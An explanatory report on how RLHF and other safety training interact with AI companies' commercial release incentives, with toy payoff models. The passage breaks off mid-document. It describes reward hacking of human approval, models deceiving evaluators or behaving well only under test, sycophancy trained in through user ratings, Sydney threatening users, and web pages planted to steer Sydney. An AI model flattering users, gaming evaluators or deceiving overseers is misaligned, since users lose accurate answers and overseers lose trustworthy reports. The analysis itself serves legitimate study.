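# Can Safety Training Change the Commercial Incentives Behind AI Releases?

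## What safety training changes and what decides a release

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network to a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into a product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that carries out long tasks. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to reduce harmful, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour.

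The companies that give a model its safety training also decide whether and when to release it, and they make money when they do. Optimists expect safety training to change the commercial incentives behind that decision, because safer models would sell better and lead to fewer lawsuits, making safety profitable. Pessimists expect the incentives to determine what the training achieves, because companies will train for whatever lets them release the product and treat safety training as one more step in making it sellable. To judge between these views, it helps to know what the training does mechanically and what goes into a decision to release.

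### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) gives a base model and a post-trained model the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant breeding and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

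The classic recipe for turning a base model into one that follows instructions comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the base model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. OpenAI used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT later that year. The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts, some of them their own and others from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The team then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but on much better text.

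Writing good answers is slow and comparing them is easier, so for about 33,000 more prompts the contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers each. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is decent for a subjective judgment but still leaves a lot of noise in the data.

The team used these pairs to train a reward model: a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, in place of text. The numbers have a precise meaning. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

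P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, it gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made, but its predictions remain imperfect. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on and about 70% of those made by other contractors.

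Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. The full procedure, from comparisons to this last step, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is to make the following as large as possible, on average over prompts x and answers y:

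r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The second part is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the answer's reward. The change is worthwhile only if it improves the reward model's score by more than that. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on, and it gives high scores to nonsense when the text is very different.

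The mathematics includes no term for safety. Safety enters through the contractors' preferences, which depend partly on their instructions. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because doing otherwise raised design questions they left for later. In the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what the team really cared about. A company can therefore make its model more or less safe by rewriting the labelling guide, without changing the mathematics.

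The training did change the model. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias.

### Feedback from models, and written principles

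Human labels are expensive, so developers now have models do much of the judging. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first well-documented case at scale. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles, and revises it, repeating this several times. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the final revisions. For the comparisons, a second model is given a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The rest of the training is the same as before, including the preference formula and the kind of penalty. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer to written safety policies as they work out an answer.

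The source of the preferences changes from people to a model, and the price falls. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased, so their quirks appear systematically in the trained system.

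Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that Anthropic's prompt asked which of two answers was less harmful, so one was always preferred even when both were bad. The objection is correct but limited, and the revision step partly answers it by revising a single answer instead of choosing between two. Written principles have one clear advantage for anyone studying incentives, which is that they record the company's choices in a document outsiders can read if the company publishes it. Labelling guides seldom get that kind of attention.

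### What critics of RLHF had found by 2023

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected problems from the method's first years and sorted them by whether better practice could fix them. Careless labelling is tractable, because developers can pay labellers properly and check their work. They called other problems fundamental, meaning that a developer would have to use a different method or compensate with other safeguards.

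The most important fundamental problem for incentives is that a reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged flat images of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping in the images.

They also give a numerical example. Answers of type A are always worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise score them 0. Even on the evaluators' own scores, B averages 4 and A averages 1. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and because comparisons record only which answer won, not by how much, a reward model fitted to them will score A about 0.4 higher than B.

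The same arithmetic can work against safety. If a type of answer reads slightly better than its rival nine times in ten and does serious damage the tenth time, it wins 90% of its comparisons, even if the evaluators spot the damage every time.

Much of the survey now seems dated. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". Developers also train with verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests), use them to build reasoning models and agents, and distil several specialist models into one. For mathematics and code, these checks replace human approval, which removes the gap between approval and correctness, at least where the check is sound. Harm is harder to check because no test suite can show whether medical advice was reckless. Training models to avoid harm therefore still relies on preferences, principles and scoring guides, and the 2023 complaint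 about approval still applies to it.

Casper and colleagues say little about money, but they note that competing laboratories face a tradeoff between caution and competitiveness. They propose audits, certification and bans on deployment until a system meets a standard. These proposals are aimed at the company, and no step in the training pipeline determines whether it releases a model.

### A rule for the release decision

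The rule below is this report's own device, far simpler than any real decision. A company releases a model now if

R(s) − C(s) − p(s)L > W

The letters stand for the following.

- s is the safety level of the model as it stands.
- R(s) is the revenue the company expects from releasing it.
- C(s) is the cost of safety the company has yet to pay: further training, monitoring, filters, and whatever it loses because the safer model performs worse (the alignment tax).
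- p(s) is the probability of a serious accident and L is what the accident would cost the company, so p(s)L is its expected accident cost.
- W is the value of waiting: what the company expects to earn, after the same deductions, if it holds the model back and releases it later. W falls when a rival is about to release, because a late product finds some of its customers gone.

Money already spent on training does not appear. It is gone whichever way the company decides.

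Suppose a company has a model ready to release. An accident would cost it $400 million, and the chance of one is 5%. Three more months of safety work would cost an extra $5 million and reduce that chance to 1%. The company faces no rival, so it expects to earn the same revenue whether it launches now or in three months.

| | Release now | Wait, no rival | Wait, rival launches first |
|---|---|---|---|
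| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of safety | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Expected accident cost to the company | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Left over | 60 | 71 | 41 |

With no rival, W is 71 and releasing now is worth 60, so the company waits and does the safety work. Then a competitor announces a launch for next month. The company now expects only 70 in revenue if it releases late, so W drops to 41 and the company releases at once, even though the model is as likely to cause an accident as it was before the announcement.

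It doesn't take a dramatic rival, either. The decision flips as soon as late revenue falls below 89, so losing 11% of sales is enough. (The rival may also eat into the revenue from an early release. What matters is that W falls by at least 11 more than R does.)

Real companies do not know p to the nearest percentage point, and they have options between releasing and waiting, such as giving a model to only a few customers. Some of their leaders may also care about more than profit. The rule still shows which considerations favor releasing, which favor waiting, and which one is absent.

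### Who else pays

L is what an accident costs the company. Suppose the accident also does 2,000 of damage to others who are never compensated, such as patients, bystanders and firms whose computers go down. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it. The expected harm to them is 100 if the chance of an accident is 5%, and 20 if it is 1%.

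Counting everybody's losses lowers the total for releasing now from 60 to −40. The total for waiting falls from 71 to 51, or from 41 to 21 with the rival. Someone who counted these losses would wait in both cases. The company waits only when there is no rival, for reasons that have nothing to do with the 2,000.

Users often get more out of a product than they pay for it. The rule leaves out that benefit too, and including it, as a full account would, could favour an early release. A company more careful than its rival can also argue that delaying its release only sends customers to a more dangerous product. If that is true, releasing might lower the total harm. But any company that thinks it is the more careful one can make this argument, so the argument needs evidence about the two products, not just the company's opinion of itself.

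### Changing behaviour and changing payoffs

People often confuse the claim that safety training changes how a model behaves with the claim that it changes what the company gains or loses by releasing the model.

There is strong evidence that safety training changes how models behave. The InstructGPT results are enough to show this, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current methods, says that post-training as a whole is best described as "structured intervention on model behavior". One can accept that these changes occur and still dispute how deep they go or how well they survive a determined attacker.

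The claim about payoffs holds only if safety training changes a term in the release rule. If no customer pays more for the 25% drop in toxic outputs, and the drop doesn't make any accident that would cost the company money less likely, then R and p(s)L don't change, and the company has the same reasons to release the model as before.

Safety training can lower p, the chance of an accident, if good behaviour in tests carries over to use. Casper and colleagues list many ways in which it may not, from users who deliberately break the model's restrictions to situations unlike anything in training. Where it does carry over, training may lead a company to release sooner. Suppose better training had already brought p down to 1% at no extra cost. Releasing now would be worth 76 and waiting would be worth 71, so the company would launch immediately even without a rival. In this example that is good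 news, since outsiders face no more risk than they would have after the delay. It might not be if the company responded by cutting other precautions, which is a question for formal market models.

C can change too, though cheaper labels alone will not change it much. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs. At Lambert's prices, labeling that many would cost at least $1 million with people and under $10,000 with a model. The saving is about 1% of the hypothetical company's revenue.

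Training can do little to change L. Courts, regulators and insurers have far more influence over what a given accident costs the company, and if they make it pay for harm to outsiders, some of the externality becomes part of L. W depends heavily on rivals. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on the study of accidents in engineered systems to make the related argument that nobody can secure a system through design choices about the model alone, because its safety also depends on who uses it and on the institutions around it. They conclude that training on feedback is "woefully insufficient" for safety. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and it doesn't show that training leaves incentives unchanged.

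That leaves R, which rises directly when a business will pay more for a chatbot because it does not insult customers. This requires no action by a court or regulator.

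## How safety training made language models easier to sell

Businesses paid for GPT-3 before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, but it was an awkward product. In an example that Ouyang and colleagues handpicked, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, wrote the story.

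A base model such as GPT-3 continues patterns in web text, where one writing assignment often follows another, so a request for a story may produce another assignment. Customers had to work around this, for instance by putting worked examples in the prompt. Training on human comparisons (RLHF) removes most of that trouble. It can also remove insults and invented facts, because the reward model combines everything the labellers care about into one score, which rises for a clearer summary as well as for a polite refusal to help with a crime. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that developers have used RLHF both to make models more useful and to make them safer. The paper, written for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, defines alignment as how far a system acts as its developer intended. That definition covers much safety training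 and a good deal of ordinary product improvement.

Training a model to be helpful doesn't necessarily make it harmless. OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of RLHF for helpfulness and a later one for harmlessness. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used the model between the two. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the AI field and gave names and reasons. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version. It did what its user wanted, but few businesses would have offered it to their customers.

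### What the InstructGPT comparisons measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The customers had typed these prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, so they reflected tasks people wanted done. About 57% of such prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, the tasks most common in academic test sets. Contractors compared the models' answers. The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), against other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

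| Opponent | Comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned only on contractors' written answers | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% ± 4 |

The result with the most obvious business value was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger and costs far more to run. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models. The training somewhat reduced performance on academic tests, but the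 team recovered most of the loss.

Two checks make the preference results more believable. Contractors who had not produced any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The customers had written their prompts for a model that follows instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3 and got nearly the same results.

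Still, these contractors were judging answers they weren't paying for, and they couldn't see what the customer was building. The study has no data on prices, sales or cancelled contracts. It measured usefulness, or something close to it, so any effect on revenue has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly safe.

The safety results were weaker than the preference results. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. The least toxic model was the one fine-tuned only on written answers, but contractors liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short. The training had mostly taught the model to follow instructions, which paying customers value whether or not the result is safe. Ouyang and colleagues write that their models' greatest limitation may be that they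 usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

### From alignment research to product development

OpenAI announced InstructGPT as part of an effort to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", as if these were one improvement. In 2023 the computer scientist Jessica Dai argued in her Gradient essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* that AI companies had a commercial reason to blur these aims. She accepts that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely want to prevent disasters. But a company's aims differ from those of its staff, and both companies must sell products and hold their market share.

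Researchers also defined their problem in a way that suited companies. They often worked on "intent alignment", a term from 2018 for an AI that is trying to do what a person wants it to do. This definition makes the problem tractable and also describes a good product, but it leaves out people who want something bad and assumes that everyone knows and agrees on what they want. The method suited companies too, since businesses were asking focus groups which version of a product they liked long before researchers asked people the same question about language models. It is also easier to choose values for a generally useful chatbot than values that would prevent a catastrophe. Dai concludes that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

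She thinks the disguise shows in the results, because the chatbots sound good but haven't changed much underneath. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name starts with M, one named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen. Both described the student as shy, studious and diligent, repeating the stereotype without using a slur.

Dai calls the fit between alignment research and product building "a bit too coincidental", but she offers little evidence beyond that observation and has no figures for staff, money or papers that moved from one kind of work to the other. Christiano's (2023) account of the early history of RLHF, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, helps somewhat. He recalls that he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, when most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive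 human judgments was impractical. He wanted it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't judge unaided, not as a way to please customers. Later his team refined the method until it looked ready for production, some members began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their effort became a separate team.

So RLHF did not originate in commerce, and Dai is right that the work moved towards products. But the history does not show that this shift deprived the harder research of resources. At about the same time, Christiano's group also started on tasks where people need AI help to judge the answer. Ouyang and colleagues address the overlap in a footnote. They write that fine-tuning on human data is common practice, but that companies usually do it to improve performance on their own use case, whereas this work was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.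 An outsider would struggle to check this distinction because it depends on purpose, and the contractors, prompts and mathematics could be the same in both cases.

The usual slogan for the training's goals is "helpful, harmless and honest", which Dai observes is also Claude's biggest selling point. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that these goals conflict and that the slogan neglects the trade-offs, including one between user-friendliness and deception. A chatbot that tells a user how sorry it is about her bad day is pleasant to talk to, but it may also leave her with a false belief about what she is talking to. Someone has to rank conflicting goals, and for InstructGPT OpenAI put helpfulness first during training. Kreuter, in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, analyses RLHF as a form of survey design and content moderation, and finds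 that the preferences it collects are "neither free-form nor pluralistic". This does not prove that revenue decides the ranking, but revenue could influence it because the company makes it.

### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, Christiano posted a defence of his RLHF research on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. He was answering the charge that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, because imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning alone) worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. RLHF would matter more with time, he argued, but by then somebody would have adopted it anyway. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, because people would underestimate it for longer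 and then catch up in a rush. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of that to RLHF. He did not believe that others would have developed it anyway. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half), no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

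Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk to the public instead of to developers, had made it easy to try, and had released it when most people didn't know how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably with GPT-4. He also thought that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. As evidence, he compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. Habryka replied that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot says, including the controversial remarks that had caused earlier ones to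 fail. Christiano attributed those failures to weaker models.

In the table of InstructGPT results, RLHF beat fine-tuning on written answers in 73% of comparisons, which is hard to square with the claim that fine-tuning works "nearly as well". But win rates don't show how much better the winner was, and text-davinci-002 had learned from highly rated answers, probably a stronger method than the one in the table. Others in the discussion who had tried the models disagreed with one another. One found ChatGPT plainly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another thought it roughly equal to text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI might also have changed the pretraining data between the two davinci models, so even comparing those two may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

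Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the investment figures. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. That made $50–125 billion dependent on products, and the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 8–20% of it. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. He was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased this broader total by $10 billion, or 2–5%.

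From this he estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected this money to go much more directly into building general AI than other investment did, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. Habryka worried even more about the number of companies now competing.

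These figures are guesses based on uncertain inputs. Another participant thought the totals were far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase. The estimates in weeks also cover the release of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one cause of that. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which by his numbers comes to four to eight weeks or more. Christiano would have given it much less. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

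Neither could settle whether companies would have adopted RLHF without the safety researchers. Meta used the same kind of training for Llama 2 in 2023, but only after ChatGPT had become a sensation. Its choice therefore offers Christiano little support, since it is weak evidence of what companies would have done if nobody had gone first.

### Sydney as a natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which users soon knew by its internal name, Sydney, argued with people and threatened some of them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had spent a few months training Sydney with supervised learning on chat transcripts, the next best thing to RLHF. If so, Sydney was roughly the chatbot that Christiano had said would do about as well as ChatGPT. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and thought it might settle their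 disagreement.

Sydney and ChatGPT make a poor natural experiment because they differed in several respects. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4, while ChatGPT had launched on a GPT-3.5 model. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting pages for it to find. Sydney repeated itself a lot, and one participant noted that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither had gone through RLHF. That suggests Microsoft did supervised training badly, so Sydney is weak evidence of what supervised training can achieve when done well. The comparison also assumes that Microsoft skipped RLHF, which was a guess that no public account of Sydney's training seems to have confirmed.

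"Unviable" was also too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product running. That limit is the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind.

The discussion of Sydney produced a better hypothesis about the commercial value of safety training. One participant guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little and does much more to prevent bad ones. Another observed that average accuracy on benign test questions can't predict how a product will behave once thousands of people are trying to embarrass the company that sells it. If they're right, comparisons of typical answers understate the value of safety training to a large company, because one hostile conversation can become front-page news. Sydney is decent evidence for this narrower claim, regardless of how it was trained.

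### Safety that the market pays for

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, treats RLHF and ChatGPT as an example of a general process. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which would outperform people at virtually any cognitive task.) In this process, alignment techniques keep each new generation of systems acceptable to consumers, governments and the media. This makes the systems better products, which attracts capital that pays for more powerful systems. Companies will fund this "market-supplied safety", as Nielsen calls it, because it helps them sell their products, and it comes to dominate the field as they grow.

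Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power that such systems confer, whoever controls them. The deep knowledge of biology that cures diseases can also help someone design a virus. Guardrails on one company's model won't prevent that, because militaries will build models without them and other people will strip them out. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an openly available model far more helpful for making pandemic agents. No customer pays for the safety that would help most, such as stopping dangerous technologies from becoming cheap and easy. Nielsen says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* similarly complains that alignment researchers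 have so far mainly brought powerful AI closer.

There is good evidence that safety training improved the product, but much less that it accelerated AI development. Nielsen reads the 2023 exchange as showing that alignment techniques will speed up superintelligence, but doesn't address how small the estimates were. An acceleration of a few weeks might still not be worthwhile if the training did nothing for long-term safety, but it could be if the training lowered the risk of disaster even slightly. Nielsen doesn't weigh the acceleration against the safety benefit, and it is hard to see where the numbers would come from.

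Guest and colleagues share some of his worries but are more hopeful about the remedy. They describe the same loop, in which a more useful model earns more money, which funds the next training run, and add that useful models also help build their successors. They think these problems can be managed and that alignment work is very beneficial overall. They also warn of a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for the release to benefit society.

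The release rule shows how this happens when applied to the earlier company, which has revenue of $100 million and safety costs of $20 million. An accident would cost the company $400 million and other people $2 billion. Suppose the company must either release the model or abandon it, so the value of waiting is zero.

| Chance of an accident | Company's gain from release | Gain counting harm to others |
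|---|---|---|
| 25% | −20 | −520 |
| 10% | 40 | −160 |
| 2% | 72 | 32 |

If the chance of harm is 25%, the company abandons the model and nobody gets hurt. Training that cuts the chance to 10% leads the company to release the model, which creates an expected loss of 160. Further training that cuts it to 2% would make the release worthwhile for everyone. With these numbers, the valley, where the company releases the model despite an expected loss overall, runs from about 3% to 20%. Guest and colleagues propose that governments close it with licences that let a regulator block a release, because the company has no reason of its own to continue to 2% unless the extra safety pays for itself.

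### Visible and hidden failures

In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the optimistic case. He argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that people who just want to be first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) should invest in alignment, because he expected the "binding constraint" on deployment to be whether a company could show that its system was safe. Society ignored covid in February 2020 and locked down a few weeks later. He predicted a similar awakening about AI and saw the front-page coverage of Sydney as an early sign of it. He expected journalists, employees, boards and security agencies all to press for proof of safety. He thought no board would approve a release while serious experts were saying that the system might start hurting people, and that "probably not" would be an unacceptable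 answer when people asked whether it would go haywire.

Aschenbrenner conceded that the reaction could be clumsy, but his argument only requires it to be strong, since even a clumsy reaction would stop a company that couldn't prove its case. He argued that solving alignment would be worth a fortune even if safety were the obstacle in only half of all possible futures. The drawback, he noted, is that companies may keep such valuable alignment techniques secret.

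One reply is that commerce fixes only the failures people can see. When a chatbot insults a customer or invents a court case, someone notices, complains and perhaps cancels a contract. Observers mistake a hidden failure for success. The standard example is deception, as when a model behaves well because it has detected a test, or gives evaluators the answers they like while pursuing something else. A company that fixes only the visible failures can charge as much as one that also fixes the hidden ones, while spending less.

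Rarity can hide a failure too, but usually only until release. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. In a set of that size, a fault that occurs once in a thousand prompts would appear about 33 times, while one that occurs once in a million would have roughly a 3% chance of appearing. When a product handles ten million prompts a day, the rarer fault occurs about ten times daily and somebody posts a screenshot. The company then has good reason to fix it, unless the first occurrence was a disaster. Having more users doesn't make deception easier to recognise, however.

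Guest and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the developer's side. User reports and standard test scores quickly show whether a model has become more useful. It is much harder to observe whether the risk of a large accident has fallen, so developers have fewer targets to work towards. Competition also discourages spending on reducing this risk, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to support work that reduces large risks without making models much more useful, such as methods for detecting when a system behaves in a novel way.

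Aschenbrenner's argument is about boards and governments, which can demand evidence that no customer would think to ask for, and he acknowledges that nobody can prevent bad behaviour they can't detect. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether good tests for hidden failures exist, and on whether boards and governments will hold up a release until a model passes them. His forecast also contains a tension, because he expects frightening incidents to alert the public, but training that removes visible failures removes many of those incidents. Christiano had already responded to a similar worry, that RLHF "covers up problems". He thought it far too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force anyone into deep fixes, since developers would just cover them up in some other way.

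Companies do some work on hidden failures, even when customers don't appear to be asking for it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic proposed building models with deliberate faults, such as deception, in order to study them. So the claim that companies neglect such work for commercial reasons can only be about how much they neglect it, which nobody in this debate measured. The InstructGPT comparisons and Microsoft's haste to restrain Sydney provide stronger evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to fix visible failures.

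Some failures stay hidden because the people who could report them have no reason to complain. Ouyang and colleagues mention a business that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which its users may not want. The business would be pleased with such a model, and many users might be too, at least while they were using it.

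## How user approval enters the training signal

Users are especially unlikely to report flattery. Someone who hears that his business plan is brilliant may well click the thumbs-up button. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A company can train for it unintentionally, because people often approve of answers that agree with them and their approval is easy to collect.

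### From paid raters to return rates

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT followed a labelling guide. Once ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could learn from them directly. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and are sometimes shown two answers and asked to pick the better one. OpenAI also tracks how many people come back.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer with a mixture of reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their clicks and usage with everyone else's.

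A company can include thumbs-up ratings in the reward, which changes how the model answers. Return rates are harder to include because nobody knows which answer brought a user back, but the company can use them to choose which of several finished versions to release. If some versions flatter users more than others, and flattery brings people back, the company will tend to choose a more flattering version even if it has kept all user feedback out of the reward.

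By April 2025, the share of users returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important yardstick at OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had an outside firm measure how often people used it, some colleagues asked why that would matter. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company watches return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable to want to know, but return rates can't show whether people come back because a chatbot is useful or because it is ingratiating.

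*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article in which people who had worked on GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, described how users' choices entered its training. ChatGPT showed users side-by-side comparisons of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model towards the answers they chose. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

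### How a small weight reverses a ranking

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious hole in it. An honest answer points out the hole, and a flattering answer praises the plan. The company's main reward, which values accuracy, gives the honest answer 7 out of 10 and the flattering one 5. Users would give them 4 and 9. If user approval has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

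honest: 7(1 − w) + 4w = 7 − 3w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The flattering answer outranks the honest one once the weight on approval passes 2/7, or about 29%, when the main reward still counts for more than twice as much. Teams can easily cross this threshold by accident. If two teams each propose a new approval signal with a weight of 20% and test it alone, both will find that the honest answer still ranks higher. But if both signals are added to the same model, their combined weight passes the threshold and the flattering answer ranks higher.

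Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. The ideal result under the objective given earlier, which uses β to penalise drift from the starting model, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, putting 20% of the weight on approval makes the honest answer about 400 times as likely as the flattering one. Putting 40% on approval makes the flattering answer about 3,000 times as likely as the honest one. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and the exact ratios depend on an arbitrary scale, but a modest change in the weight on approval can produce a large change in behaviour on any single prompt.

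### What the preference data rewards

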